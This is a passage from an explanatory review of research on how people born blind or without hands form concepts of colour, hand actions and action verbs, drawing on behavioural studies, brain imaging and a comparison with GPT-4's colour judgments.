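| Differences within pairs, compared with GPT-4 | 0.23 (not significant) | 0.60 |

Like the blind and sighted participants, GPT-4 gave more colours to objects for which colours would be useful, and the size of this effect did not differ significantly between GPT-4 and either group. Hauptman and colleagues conclude that language contains much information about colourfulness but that GPT-4 does not fully capture how people judge it. GPT-4's strangest estimate was for scrapbooking tape, nearly five standard deviations above its average. Sighted people put the tape below their average, and blind people put it somewhat above theirs.

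The correlations of 0.50 with GPT-4 are lower than those with the reference group, but the reference averages the guesses of 40 people, which removes most of their individual quirks, while GPT-4 is a single model. A fairer standard is how well one person matches another. The average correlation between two members of a group is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), where W is Kendall's W and m is the number of members. The published values of W give about 0.51 for two blind people and 0.55 for two sighted people. GPT-4 therefore agreed with a typical participant almost as well as another participant would have.

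The differences within pairs can also be interpreted in more than one way. Hauptman and colleagues take them as a sign that blind people and GPT-4 learn from language in partly different ways. Yet GPT-4 matched blind people at least as well as sighted people did, and it matched sighted people poorly. These figures are uncertain because there were only 30 pairs, but the pattern is what one would expect if blind people and GPT-4 drew on much the same information in language, while sighted people also remembered what they had seen.

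A larger difficulty is that an object's purpose and its real appearance usually go together. Fairy tale books benefit from many colours, and they usually have them, so people describe them that way. A blind person who had often heard about illustrated fairy tales could answer correctly without considering what the colours are for. The correlation with purpose also reveals little about how people reach their answers. Sighted people's guesses followed purpose as closely as blind people's did, even though some sighted participants explained that they were thinking of books they owned.

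GPT-4's explanations of its answers don't settle the question either. When asked about the manual, it began a sentence with "Most I've seen", though it had never seen one. A sensible explanation can have nothing to do with how the answer was produced, and this may sometimes be true of people too. It is also not certain that GPT-4 lacked visual training, since *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* treats it as a model that learns from vision as well as language.

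The invented objects in the earlier study by Kim, Aheimer and colleagues are better evidence for inference. But the participants did hear that the Enly was a gem, and a good enough learner of word statistics might know that gems of one kind tend to match. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* describes a claim about the limits of word statistics that ran into this problem. People readily see that a shirt, as well as a towel, could be used for drying, but an early measure based on word statistics did not pick this up. In later work, the probabilities that GPT-3, a predecessor of GPT-4, assigned to such sentences did reflect which uses make sense.

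To test whether people use more than word statistics, researchers can measure how much of people's behaviour a language model predicts and then see what is left. Hauptman and colleagues' data would allow such a test. If the ratings of purpose still predicted blind people's guesses after accounting for GPT-4's guesses, blind people would probably be using something that this model had not taken from text. If the ratings no longer predicted them, the result would be harder to interpret, because GPT-4 might itself have acquired something like a causal model of why things are colourful, a possibility Hauptman and colleagues leave open. They also point out that GPT-4 has far more text and memory than any person, so it could produce similar answers from memory where people must work them out.

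### First words for things a child cannot perceive

Adults have had decades to hear about colour, so Campbell and colleagues studied toddlers, using parents' reports of which of 30 words their children said. Ten words were visual (such as "see" and "blue"), ten were about sound ("moo", "loud") and ten were abstract ("time", "pretend"). Blind toddlers were less likely to say the visual words than sighted toddlers with vocabularies of the same size, but they did not reliably lag on the sound or abstract words. In the researchers' model, the ratio of blind to sighted children's odds of saying a word was about seven times lower for visual words than for words about sound.

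Blind toddlers say words like "time", which name things nobody can see or touch, as often as matched sighted toddlers do, so they have no general difficulty with words for things they cannot perceive. They seem to lag only on words whose meanings other children can see. Even so, some blind toddlers used colour words at 16 months. Children that young were probably not reasoning about why things have colours, and some may have been repeating words they had heard, so the theory-like knowledge of blind adults presumably develops later.

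The study also included deaf children, who provide a rough test of how much early language helps with such words. Twenty of them were learning spoken English with cochlear implants, which restore some hearing and which they had received at about 15 months on average. They were less likely than hearing children with equal vocabularies to say abstract words, visual words and words about sound. The gap was larger for abstract words than for visual ones, but no larger for words about sound than for visual ones. This fits the idea that children need language most for meanings they can't perceive. However, the implant users had missed both sounds and speech, and the study can't separate the effects of the two.

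Children learning American Sign Language did not show the same pattern. Campbell and colleagues compared 72 deaf children who had signed from birth with 36 who began between 6 and 42 months of age. The late learners were no further behind on abstract signs than on visual ones, and a pooled analysis of early and late learners of both languages had the same result. The researchers suspect that the late learners produced too few abstract words for any extra delay to show. Some deaf children signed "hear" at 18 months.

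Parents of blind children might overlook words they don't expect to hear, but checks against recorded speech suggest that their reports are generally reliable. The lag also probably isn't due to blind children hearing fewer visual words, because their parents seem to use these words about as often as other parents do.

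## Whether people born without hands understand hand actions in the ordinary way

Unlike blind children learning about colour, children born without hands can watch hands at work every day, but they have no experience of making the movements or feeling them. If the direct-matching hypothesis is right, this should make them less efficient than other people at recognising sewing or guitar playing.

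### Actions in plain view

Vannuscorps and Caramazza tested this prediction in eight experiments with five people born with absent or severely shortened upper limbs (*Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, 2016). On the whole, the five perceived, understood and remembered arm and hand actions as efficiently as people with typical bodies. They could also use the details of a movement to judge the action's likely outcome and the actor's state of mind.

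People who watch a moving arm tend to see it slightly ahead of its true position, but not when the position ahead would be awkward for a real arm. The five participants also made this error, with the same exception. Researchers had treated the error as a sign that the viewer's own motor system was simulating how the movement would continue. But the participants had never moved such an arm, so they must have learned what arms can do in some other way, most likely by watching. Ostarek and Bottini describe a related result, that people born without hands move their eyes ahead of a hand action they are watching, as other people do.

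However, the five were not ordinary in every respect. *Motor simulation does not underlie action perception* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2015), a conference abstract on the same experiments, described them as matching controls of similar age and education in accuracy and speed. The published paper added "despite some variability", and this variability later led the researchers to test three more people and change part of their conclusion.

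For actions in plain view, the larger sample confirmed the original result. In their 2023 study, Vannuscorps and Caramazza asked viewers to name actions that an actress mimed in clips that got longer at each step. In 16 of the 20 actions, only her arms moved, so viewers could not use movements of the rest of her body as clues. The eight people born without upper limbs needed a median of 4.3 steps to recognise an action and the 27 controls needed 4.7, both a little under a second of film. The data were six times more probable if the eight were at least as good as the controls than if they were worse.

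This task measures how much of an action people need to see, not how quickly they recognise it. Viewers answered in their own time after each clip, and some may have worked out the answer by deliberate reasoning. The evidence on speed comes from earlier experiments and depends largely on tests that compare one person at a time with a control group. Even if these tests had only a 60% chance of detecting a deficit of two standard deviations in each person, they would miss a deficit that large in all five original participants only about once in a hundred times. But they could easily have missed a smaller delay, and Vannuscorps and Caramazza accept that simulation may make recognition somewhat faster or less effortful for people who have hands.

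### How sight could be enough

To explain how people can recognise actions they have never performed, Vannuscorps and Caramazza propose that viewers match what they see to stored descriptions of known actions. Heilman and Rothi had earlier called this store the "input praxicon". On this account, the visual system first breaks a movement down into units that specify which body parts matter, how they are bent, where they are, which way they face and how they move. The system then compares these units with the stored descriptions. If a description fits reasonably well, the viewer recognises the action at once and can retrieve what they know about it, such as its purpose, the tool it requires and how much force it takes. The description of waving goodbye, for example, might specify a raised arm, an open palm and a repeated sideways movement, and leave out the legs.

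Such a description is abstract, like a reader's knowledge of the letter M, which covers both a large red M in one typeface and a small green m in another. People can presumably acquire these descriptions by watching others, even if they have no hands. Vannuscorps and Caramazza admit that nobody has worked out exactly what the descriptions contain.

### Actions reduced to moving dots

If recognition depends on matching a scene to stored descriptions, it should become harder when the scene looks unlike anything the viewer has seen before. The 2016 and 2023 studies therefore included the point-light animations, which showed actions only as moving dots. They included 20 arm actions, such as fishing and playing the violin, and 20 other actions that depend mostly on the legs, such as walking backwards. In a preliminary test, young adults who saw all the dots correctly named 88% of the arm actions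 and 94% of the others. Another group, who saw the animations without the dots at the elbows and wrists, named only 8% of the arm actions but 92% of the others.

The table gives the median number of actions that participants recognised, out of 20.

| | Arm actions | Leg actions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born without hands (7 people) | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Controls (27 people) | 14 | 17 | 3 |

The table leaves out the eighth participant, who has no legs either, because leg actions could not serve as a baseline for her.

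The seven people scored eight actions lower on arm actions than on leg actions, while the controls scored only about three lower. The important result is the difference between these two gaps, which statisticians call an interaction. If the seven were simply bad at reading moving dots, they should also have done badly on leg actions, but their median there was slightly higher than that of the controls. The controls' scores show that arm actions are harder to recognise from dots, but this accounts for only about three of the eight actions, and the other five or so still need explaining. This difference would be fairly unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.008), and the data were about seven times more probable with an interaction than without one.

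Comparing the two groups only on arm actions gives weaker evidence. The difference was significant (p = 0.03), but the Bayes factor was only 1.6, which is close to no evidence either way. People differ a good deal in how well they recognize actions from moving dots, and using each person's score for leg actions as a baseline removes much of this variation.

The people born without hands might also have been less familiar with these particular arm actions. To check, Vannuscorps and Caramazza showed participants ordinary films of an actor miming the same 20 actions. The eight people born without upper limbs recognised 19.9 on average and the controls 19.5. Only one of the eight missed an action, which was playing golf. With scores this close to the maximum, the check could not have revealed a slight difficulty, but it does show that the people born without upper limbs knew the actions they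 had trouble with when only the dots were visible.

The participant without legs did worse than the controls on both arm and leg actions. This could be because people use their own bodies to interpret the dots, but a general difficulty with dots would produce the same result. Three of the eight, including two of the seven in the table, took the tests at home over a video link. A different screen might make the dots harder to read, though it should affect arm and leg actions alike.

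Individual results were more mixed than the medians. Among the original five participants, three had clear difficulty with the arm actions, but two had slightly less difficulty than the controls' scores would predict. In 2016 Vannuscorps and Caramazza took these two as proof that vision can interpret even very sparse images without help from the motor system. They later calculated that about 30% of people with typical bodies would have a larger advantage for arm actions than these two had. The two might therefore have done even better if they had grown up with ordinary arms. Nobody can know this for any one person, so the researchers needed a larger group.

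Another possible explanation of the dots result is that people with arms know more about how arms move from a lifetime of seeing their own, without any covert imitation. Evidence from paralysis counts somewhat against this. Vannuscorps and Caramazza cite studies in which people with paralysis on one side of the body or in the legs also had difficulty with dot figures, though many had presumably seen and used their limbs normally for years. Earlier researchers took this difficulty as a sign that the motor system helps people recognise actions in general. Because the people born without hands had trouble only with the dots, Vannuscorps and Caramazza think the motor system probably helps only with images that are hard to make out.

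### Three routes to recognition

In their revised theory, Vannuscorps and Caramazza propose that people can recognise an action in three ways. Usually, they rapidly match what they see to stored visual descriptions, which the theory calls "core action recognition". When this fails, people who have the relevant limb can covertly copy the movement, even if they don't yet know what it means. Copying can keep the movement in mind after the visual impression has faded, much as repeating a telephone number helps someone remember it. This gives the viewer more time to work out which known action would fit.

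Copying can also activate an action that the viewer has performed before. Vannuscorps and Caramazza compare this to patients who can no longer recognise letters by sight but can identify them by tracing their shapes, because they know which letters those movements produce. This third route closely resembles the direct matching that Rizzolatti and colleagues described, but Vannuscorps and Caramazza treat it only as a backup.

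People born without hands have only the visual route for hand actions. This explains their trouble with the dots, but not why they do so well with ordinary films when other people have two more routes. Vannuscorps and Caramazza answer that when several routes are available, performance depends only on the most efficient one. If vision identifies a mimed guitar player almost at once, the slower routes add nothing.

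The researchers introduced this assumption to fit the results they already had, and they describe the theory as at an early stage. But the assumption also fits some independent evidence. Using brain stimulation to interfere with the motor system affects recognition more in people who find the task hard, and sometimes only in them. This test is imperfect because the motor system is connected to visual areas, so disturbing one can affect the other.

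Outside the laboratory, the backup routes might help when an actor is partly hidden, the viewer has poor eyesight or the action is unfamiliar. This is still a hypothesis, since people seldom see others as a dozen dots. If it is right, someone born without hands should have no trouble recognising that a friend across the table is knitting, but might have more trouble than most people in a dim room.

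### Keeping a hand posture in mind

An experiment on short-term memory supports the idea that copying a movement helps people remember it. In *Impaired short-term memory for hand postures in individuals born without hands*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza compared seven people born without upper limbs with 19 controls. In each of 64 trials, participants saw two pictures of a pair of hands, for three seconds each. The hands were crossed or parallel, showed their palms or backs, and had either all fingers or only the index finger extended. After another three seconds, participants saw a third picture and said whether it matched one of the first two.

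The people born without hands did clearly worse than the controls. The published statistics imply a large difference, about 1.4 standard deviations, though a sample of seven gives only a rough estimate. In a second task, participants saw a chequered pattern for one second and had to reproduce it five seconds later. The two groups did equally well, so the people born without hands did not have poor visual memory in general. They were also about ten years younger than the controls on average, which if anything should have helped them.

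Earlier researchers had found that tapping the fingers disrupts memory for postures. But tapping can also disrupt memory for things unrelated to bodies, so those experiments did not show that people remember postures by imitating them. The comparison with people who cannot imitate hand postures tests this more directly. Vannuscorps and Caramazza suggest that short-term memory has a motor component, in addition to the verbal and visual ones that researchers already recognise. On this view, covert imitation may mainly help people remember a movement rather than understand it.

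This result differs from that of the 2016 study, in which people born without hands remembered arm and hand actions normally. One possible reason is that a familiar action has a name and a purpose, so a person who has recognised hammering can remember "hammering". It is harder to find a short label for two crossed hands with palms showing and index fingers extended.

### Telling left hands from right

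Researchers have also studied whether people without hands can tell left hands from right ones. In the usual task, participants see drawings of single hands turned to various angles and say whether each is a left or a right hand. People with hands answer more slowly when the position shown would be hard for their own hand to reach. For example, they are faster with hands turned towards the middle of the body than away from it, because it is easier to turn one's own hand inwards. The standard explanation is that they imagine moving their own hand into the position shown.

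Vannuscorps, Pillon and Andres (2012), in *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task*, gave this task to D.C., a man of 51 who had no left arm and only two fingers on a short right upper arm. He was correct 97% of the time and took 1.24 seconds on average, compared with 91% and 1.28 seconds for seven controls. He also slowed down at much the same awkward angles as they did. Because the controls were few and varied widely in speed, D.C. would have had to average about 2.2 seconds to be significantly slower. But he was slightly faster than their average, so the data show no sign of a deficit.

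D.C. had at least some experience of moving an upper arm. To rule out the influence of such experience, Vannuscorps and Caramazza, in *Typical biomechanical bias in the perception of congenitally absent hands*, tested P.M., a 27-year-old woman with no arms at all. She took 1.5 seconds to respond to hands turned inwards and 2.2 seconds to respond to hands turned outwards. Because people see awkward positions less often, the researchers also asked P.M. how often she saw each one. After they allowed for her answers, her response times still correlated strongly (0.74) with other people's ratings of how awkward the positions were.

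P.M. might have imagined moving her feet instead, but feet cannot reach most of these positions. A hand can turn inwards by up to 180 degrees, but a foot by only about 30. Like the controls, D.C. was also slower to judge drawings of feet than of hands, which would be odd if he solved the hand task by imagining his feet. P.M.'s visual knowledge of hands therefore seems to include which positions are hard for hands to reach.

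Other people born without hands have done less well. Ostarek and Bottini report that people born missing one or both hands typically take about a second longer than controls to answer. According to Vannuscorps and Caramazza, Maimon-Mor and colleagues found that people born with one incomplete hand performed unusually when the drawings showed complicated finger and wrist positions, whereas the people in Vannuscorps and Caramazza's own studies had judged simpler positions.

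These differences would make sense if people with hands first form a visual impression and then check it by imagining their own hand in that position. People who have never had hands can rely on the visual impression, which may be good enough for simple postures but not for complicated ones. This explanation resembles the one for the moving dots, but it does not account for the people born without hands who are slow even in the standard task.

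*Hand movement observation by individuals born without hands* (Funk, Shiffrar and Brugger, 2005) provides the clearest case against an ordinary visual understanding of arms. Funk and colleagues used two photographs of a person that differed only in the position of an arm or hand. When the photographs alternate quickly, viewers see the limb move by the shortest path, even if a real joint could not move that way. When they alternate more slowly, people with arms tend to see a longer path that a real limb could follow. The study included six controls and two people born without complete arms. One, A.Z., vividly felt arms and hands she had never had and could move these phantom limbs at will. The other, C.L., had never felt phantom limbs.

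Like the controls, A.Z. generally saw impossible movements when the gap between the photographs was 135 milliseconds and possible ones when it was just over a second. C.L. saw impossible movements whatever the gap. He had also failed to show the usual pattern of response times when telling left limbs from right. Funk and colleagues suggested that A.Z.'s years of experience with phantom movements had shaped how she saw other people's arms, much as real movements do for people with arms.

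This may be true of A.Z., but besides her phantoms she had short upper arms that she could move, while C.L. had neither arms nor phantoms. P.M. also had neither, yet she was sensitive to what hands can do, and none of the five people in the 2016 study reported phantoms either. So people can see arms and hands in the ordinary way without having phantom limbs. But C.L.'s results show that a lifetime of watching other people's arms does not guarantee this. Funk and colleagues called their findings preliminary, and two people are too few to tell whether C.L. or P.M. is more typical.

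### Paralysed faces and unusually good vision

People born with facial paralysis are a parallel case, because they see smiles and frowns all their lives but cannot copy them, even covertly. Vannuscorps and Caramazza report that some of them read lips and recognise facial expressions as well as controls do, and in much the same way. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* (2020) calls this an "existence proof" that vision can support efficient recognition without motor simulation.

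A few people who do well are enough to show that good performance is possible with facial paralysis, but we can't infer much from so few about the average person with the condition. Researchers who test many people and emphasise the best performers also need to show that those people did not do well by luck. Using several demanding tasks makes lucky success less likely.

People with paralysed faces or missing hands might have developed unusually good vision to compensate, and *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* raises this possibility for two of its participants. If so, their results would show what a brain can learn to do without simulation, but not what most people's brains do. Vannuscorps and Caramazza doubt this explanation for people born without hands. Some patients who lose control of their movements as adults also recognise actions normally,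 even though they have had much less time to adapt. People born without hands also show the same biases as other people, which would be surprising if they used a different method.

Any compensation is probably also narrow, judging by the scores on other visual tasks. The people born without hands were no better than the controls at remembering chequered patterns, and only slightly better, if at all, at recognising leg actions in dot animations. They might still have learned to observe hands more closely than most people do, but if so, the extra skill did not overcome their difficulty with recognising arm actions in the animations or remembering hand postures.

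### Verbs for actions one has never performed

Understanding a word for an action is different from recognising the action. If motor experience forms part of the meaning of "shovel" or "write", people should process the word more efficiently when they have performed the action. Vannuscorps and Caramazza tested this in *Conceptual processing of action verbs with and without motor representations* (2019) with D.C. and a 47-year-old woman whose short arms ended in hands with some fingers missing. D.C. writes, types and eats with his feet, but cannot use a hammer or a saw. The woman drives a car but cannot use a needle or a shovel.

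The two participants and 20 controls saw French verbs on a screen and decided as fast as they could whether each referred to a concrete action, which involves visible body movement, or an abstract one, such as hoping. Afterwards they said which of the concrete actions they had performed. The researchers kept only the verbs for actions that all the relevant controls had performed. D.C. had performed 116 of these actions and never performed 40, while the woman had performed 130 and never performed 28.

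To account for both speed and accuracy, Vannuscorps and Caramazza divided each person's average response time by the proportion of correct answers, so lower scores were better. Someone who averaged 900 milliseconds and was right 90% of the time would score 1,000. They compared the scores for the two sets of verbs. The controls had performed all the actions, so any difference between their scores for the two sets had to come from something else, such as how common the verbs were or how easy they were to picture. If motor experience helps, D.C. and the woman should have had a larger advantage for the actions they had performed than the controls had for the same verbs.

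Neither D.C. nor the woman had an unusually large advantage. Five of D.C.'s nine controls had a larger advantage than he did, and five of the woman's eleven controls had a larger one than she did. Vannuscorps and Caramazza conclude that motor experience is not an important part of what these verbs mean.

The data are too uncertain to support such a firm conclusion. The researchers estimated that 64% of typical people would have a larger advantage than D.C., but the true figure could plausibly be from 27% to 92%. For the woman, the estimate was 33%, with a range from 4% to 75%. If the true figure were 4%, her advantage would be unusually large. The experiment therefore gives no sign that motor experience helps, but it can't rule out a moderate benefit.

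The task also limits what the study can show, because a person can decide that shovelling is a concrete action without knowing much about it. Vannuscorps and Caramazza chose the task because earlier research suggests that it is especially sensitive to how much knowledge people associate with a word, and that people retrieve motor information while doing it. Both participants responded faster to verbs that were easier to picture, which the researchers take as a sign that the task was sensitive enough. Still, a harder question, such as whether shovelling is more like raking or sweeping, would reveal more. Researchers could answer it by collecting similarity ratings, as Bedny and colleagues did with blind people.

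### Simulating a hand action with the feet

Supporters of motor theories can reply that people born without hands do simulate hand actions, but with other parts of the body. In *Aplasics Born without Hands Mirror the Goal of Hand Actions*, Gazzola, van der Worp and colleagues (2007) scanned the brains of two people born without arms or hands while they watched hand actions. The team included Rizzolatti, whose group had proposed direct matching. Watching hand actions activated parts of the brain that these people use to move their feet and mouths. A person without hands who sees a hand pick up a cup might therefore understand the action by simulating picking up a cup with their toes. On this view, the simulation has to match the actor's goal but not the limb the actor uses.

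This reply protects the theory from the results with ordinary films, because nearly everyone in these studies can achieve many of the same goals with their feet. But Vannuscorps and Caramazza argue that the foot activity comes too late to explain recognition. Only a viewer with a hand can copy a hand's posture without knowing what the hand is doing. To respond with a foot movement that serves the same goal, the viewer must already have identified the goal. On their account, the viewer recognises the action by sight, and this activates the movements the viewer would use to do the same thing, just as recognising a picture of a dog activates the word "dog".

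The argument is strongest for actions that look quite different when people perform them with their feet. Toes closing around a cup look like fingers closing around one, so a viewer might match the two movements by shape before knowing the goal. When someone mimes playing the violin, it is much harder to see how a viewer could find the right foot movement without first recognising the action. Many people born without hands have probably never played a violin with their feet, so they would have no foot movement to match to it.

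Some of the behavioural results also suggest that foot simulation adds little. The participant without legs recognised all 20 actions when an actor mimed them on film, though she could still have simulated some with her mouth. The seven participants with legs had trouble with the dot animations of arm actions, so any simulation with their feet did not make up for the missing hands on the task where they most needed help. A supporter of goal simulation could answer that the dots reveal too little of the goal to start the simulation. But then the viewer would have to see the goal before simulating it, as Vannuscorps and Caramazza claim.

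Gazzola and colleagues' results can't show whether motor activity comes before or after recognition. Their scanner tracked changes in blood flow, which take seconds, while people recognise a familiar action in a fraction of that time. Researchers could learn more by briefly disturbing the foot area of the motor cortex in people born without hands while they watch hand actions. If this made them slower to recognise actions they perform with their feet, but not actions they have never performed, simulating the goal would seem to be part of how they recognise what they see.

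## Whether the same concept is stored in the brain in the same way

Two people can give the same answer while relying on different knowledge. A sighted person and a blind person may agree that red is closer to orange than to green, but the sighted person may recall how the colours look while the blind person recalls what people say about them. Tests of behaviour can easily miss such differences, so researchers have looked for them in the brain. They have found a clear difference for colour and a much smaller one for animals, verbs about light and hand actions.

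### What brain scans can show

Most of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as a sign of how active each part of the brain is. The simplest analysis asks whether an area responds more strongly to one kind of word than to another. But an area could respond equally strongly to "red" and "blue" and still distinguish between them, so researchers also use finer methods.

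One of these relies on adaptation, the tendency of brain cells to respond less when the same thing comes up again. For example, a person might hear "red" followed by "orange", and later "red" followed by "blue". If a brain area responds less to the first pair than to the second, it probably represents red and orange in partly the same way, and so carries information about which colours are alike. An area that registered only that both words name colours would respond equally to the two pairs.

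Pattern analysis, which includes representational similarity analysis, measures how activity varies from point to point within a brain area. If "lemon" and "canary" produce more similar patterns than "lemon" and "crow", the area may carry information about colour. Researchers can also train a program to identify a word's category from its activity pattern, then test it on words not used in training.

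All this evidence is correlational, so it can't show whether the activity helps the person answer. Ostarek and Bottini therefore use imaging to supplement tests of performance. A similar response in the same place doesn't guarantee the same content either, because each point in a scan averages over a huge number of cells.

### Colour

In *Brain Regions Involved in Conceptual Retrieval in Sighted and Blind People*, Bottini, Ferraro and colleagues (2020) scanned sighted and early blind people while they judged how alike two colours or two actions were. Overall activity for action words was similar in the two groups. For colour words it differed somewhat, though not in visual areas. The groups differed more sharply in the adaptation analysis. In sighted people, pairs of similar colours produced adaptation in the visual cortex at the back of the brain, in a region that also responds to colours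 people see. Blind people showed no such effect there, but showed stronger adaptation in parts of the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, that also process language.

The participants' own ratings determined which pairs counted as similar, so the result probably isn't just due to blind people having different ideas about which colours are alike. More surprisingly, the same difference appeared for actions. Similar actions produced adaptation in visual areas only in sighted people, even though overall activity for action words looked much the same in both groups. Comparing only overall activity would have missed this difference.

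*Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (2020), by Wang, Men and colleagues, compared how sighted people and people born blind represent the colours of familiar things, such as fruits and vegetables. In sighted people, things of similar colour produced similar patterns of activity in a visual colour region. In both groups, they produced similar patterns in the upper front part of the left temporal lobe (the left dorsal anterior temporal lobe). Sighted people therefore seem to store the fact that lemons are yellow in at least two forms, and people born blind seem to share only one of them.

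The neuroscientist Yanchao Bi, who worked on that study, built a general theory on such results in *Dual coding of knowledge in the human brain* (2021). Bi proposes that people store knowledge in two codes, one derived from the senses and one from language. The language code depends on the dorsal anterior temporal lobe and a wider language network. A blind person would have only the language code for colour, but both codes for anything they can touch or hear.

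Research on shape fits this theory. In *Nonvisual and Visual Object Shape Representations in Occipitotemporal Cortex*, blind and sighted people listened to the names of 33 objects. In both groups, objects with more similar shapes tended to produce more similar patterns of activity in a brain area that processes the shapes of visible objects. Touch may provide the knowledge of shape that this area needs, as Locke would have expected.

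The visual cortex may hold some knowledge of appearance even in blind people. In *Semantic representations in the visual cortex of blind and sighted humans*, 20 blind and 27 sighted Polish speakers heard and read 20 nouns. In both groups, activity in the visual cortex reflected how physically alike the things were, but not how alike they were in kind. Because participants pressed buttons to answer questions about physical properties, one reviewer worried that the presses might explain this result. If the result holds, the difference for colour arises more because no other sense can detect colour than because the visual cortex can't hold what blind people know.

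### Does the visual code matter?

A sighted person's visual code for colour may be an important part of the concept or an optional addition to it. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* describes an older theory that it is optional, in which everyone has the same abstract "core" for a concept, and people who can perceive the thing also have a procedure for identifying it. They use the procedure only when a task requires it. For example, sighted people activate colour areas of the brain when deciding whether a school bus is closer in colour to an egg yolk or to butter, a more precise comparison than most tasks outside a laboratory require.

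Bi's theory and the core theory agree about which parts of the brain are active, but disagree about what counts as the concept. Scans alone can't settle this. Brain damage is more informative because it can show what people lose when a brain area is damaged. Ostarek and Bottini report that patients with damaged colour perception often have damaged colour knowledge too, but that some lose the perception and keep the knowledge. This suggests that the visual code isn't essential to colour knowledge. However, such a patient might pass an easy test by remembering that "green" goes with "grass".

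The two codes may also depend on each other. *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex* compared 33 people who had had strokes with 35 controls, according to Neuroscience News' *Color Knowledge Tied to Language-Visual Brain Circuitry*. People with stronger connections between language areas and the visual areas that store object colours had clearer colour patterns there and knew more about the colours of objects. Differences in the strokes or in the ability to recognise a patch of colour did not explain this.

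The paper's full title includes the stronger claim that such knowledge "requires" a connection with the language system. That cannot be true of every brain. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain*, report that monkeys, which have no developed language, also represent the colours of objects. But people who have talked about colours all their lives might come to depend on language even for what they have seen. If so, a sighted person's knowledge of how bananas look is less purely visual than the contrast with blind people suggests.

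### "Rainbow", "rain" and "freedom"

Striem-Amit, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind*, asked whether a blind person's brain treats a rainbow, which that person can't perceive, in the same way as freedom, which nobody can perceive. Researchers usually study abstract concepts by comparing words such as "freedom" with words such as "cup". But unlike a cup, freedom can't be perceived and isn't an object that anyone could point to. A rainbow separates these two differences for blind people, because it is an object that they can't perceive but others can point to.

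Twelve people born blind and 14 sighted people listened to Mandarin words in the scanner. Some words named things that people perceive only by sight, such as "rainbow", "island" and "red". Others named comparable things that people can also perceive through other senses, such as "rain", "beach" and "square". The two sets of words were similar in familiarity, in the age at which people learn them and in several other respects.

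The researchers focused on the left anterior temporal lobe. Its upper part responded more to "freedom" than to "cup" in both blind and sighted people, but it responded more to "rainbow" than to "rain" only in blind people. This difference between the groups appeared again in a second scanning session with the same participants. The outer side of the lobe responded more to "freedom" than to "rainbow" in both groups, apparently because freedom is not an object. The inner side responded more to "rain" than to "rainbow" in blind people, but this was only a trend in the second session.

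For a blind person, "red" and "rainbow" draw on an area that everyone uses for "freedom", though the brain still distinguishes a rainbow from something that is not an object. An embodied account would predict some such difference between blind and sighted people, because the difference depends on what a person can perceive. But blind people use the same system as sighted people, who also have concepts of things they can't perceive, such as quarks and black holes. Striem-Amit and colleagues expect the same area to handle those concepts, but they did not test this because such words are rarer and people learn them later.

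Harvard Gazette's *Making sense of how the blind ‘see’ color* (2019) says this study suggests that blind and sighted people experience visual things differently but share an understanding of them. This is a reasonable summary of the wider research, but the scans are better evidence of a difference than of a shared understanding.

The result can be reconciled with Wang and colleagues' finding that the upper part of the lobe represents object colours in both groups. The area may hold similar information in everyone but be more active in people who have no visual code. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

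### Animals and sparkling lights

The best evidence that blind and sighted people's brains handle visual concepts alike comes from *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision*. In this study, 21 blind and 22 sighted participants heard pairs of words, such as "the robin, the owl" or "to sparkle, to glow", and rated how similar the words were on a scale of 1 to 4. The nouns named birds, mammals, natural places and built places. The verbs described light, sound, hand actions and mouth actions.

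The average ratings of blind and sighted people correlated at 0.70 for animals and 0.86 for places. For verbs of light the correlation was 0.85, close to the 0.88 for other verbs. Blind people therefore differed from sighted people more over animals, which they can sometimes hear or touch, than over sparkling, which they cannot perceive. The researchers suggest that sighted city dwellers know little about sparrows and finches except what they look like, so they judge by appearance. Verbs of light differ mainly in how strong and steady the light is, which is easier to learn from conversation than the many small differences between birds.

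Blind participants agreed with one another less than sighted participants did, even about verbs (0.33 compared with 0.50). Bedny and colleagues had found no such gap for visual verbs in their longer and more detailed study. The gap may be related to making quick judgments in a scanner, but it is a reason not to call the two groups' behaviour identical.

Despite the disagreement about animals, part of the precuneus, an area on the inner surface of the brain towards the back, responded more to animals than to places in both groups. The researchers also trained a program to classify the nouns from patterns of brain activity. It told animals from places in both groups, but more accurately in sighted people. Noisier scans of blind people wouldn't easily explain this difference, because the program classified the verbs equally well in both groups. The brain's distinction between animals and places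 may be somewhat less sharp in people who have never seen either.

For verbs, the researchers looked at an area in and around the left middle temporal gyrus, on the side of the brain. It responded equally strongly to verbs of light in both groups. The area also responds to "to think" and "the hurricane", which counts against the earlier view that it stores images of visible movement. Researchers held that view partly because the area is close to others that process such movement, but the older studies averaged across people in a way that could have blurred neighbouring areas together.

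A supporter of embodied accounts could reply that the area stores visual images in sighted people and something else, such as sounds, in blind people. The researchers accept that their data can't rule out such a difference, but they see no evidence for it. They also argue that sound and touch could hardly teach a blind person that shining is more like glowing than like flashing. This seems too strong, because sounds can also be steady or intermittent.

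Their more direct evidence comes from the program's mistakes. If two groups represent verbs in the same way, the program should confuse the same kinds of verb in both. The tables of its answers for the two groups correlated at 0.55. This is only modest support, because the tables also include correct answers. A program that is usually right for both groups will produce somewhat similar tables even if its mistakes differ. The program could also distinguish verbs of light from verbs of sound in blind people but not in sighted people. One would expect the opposite if only sighted people had visual images in that part of the brain.

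In the study, no visual area responded more to "sparkle" in sighted people than in blind people, which is puzzling if sighted people use a visual code for the yellow of a lemon. The researchers speculate that people need to remember a lemon's colour to recognise a lemon, but don't need a stored image of flashing to obey the instruction to drive until they see a flashing light. The method may also help explain the discrepancy, since Bottini and colleagues found their difference with an adaptation analysis, which nobody has yet reported for verbs of light.

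### Brains that have never controlled a hand

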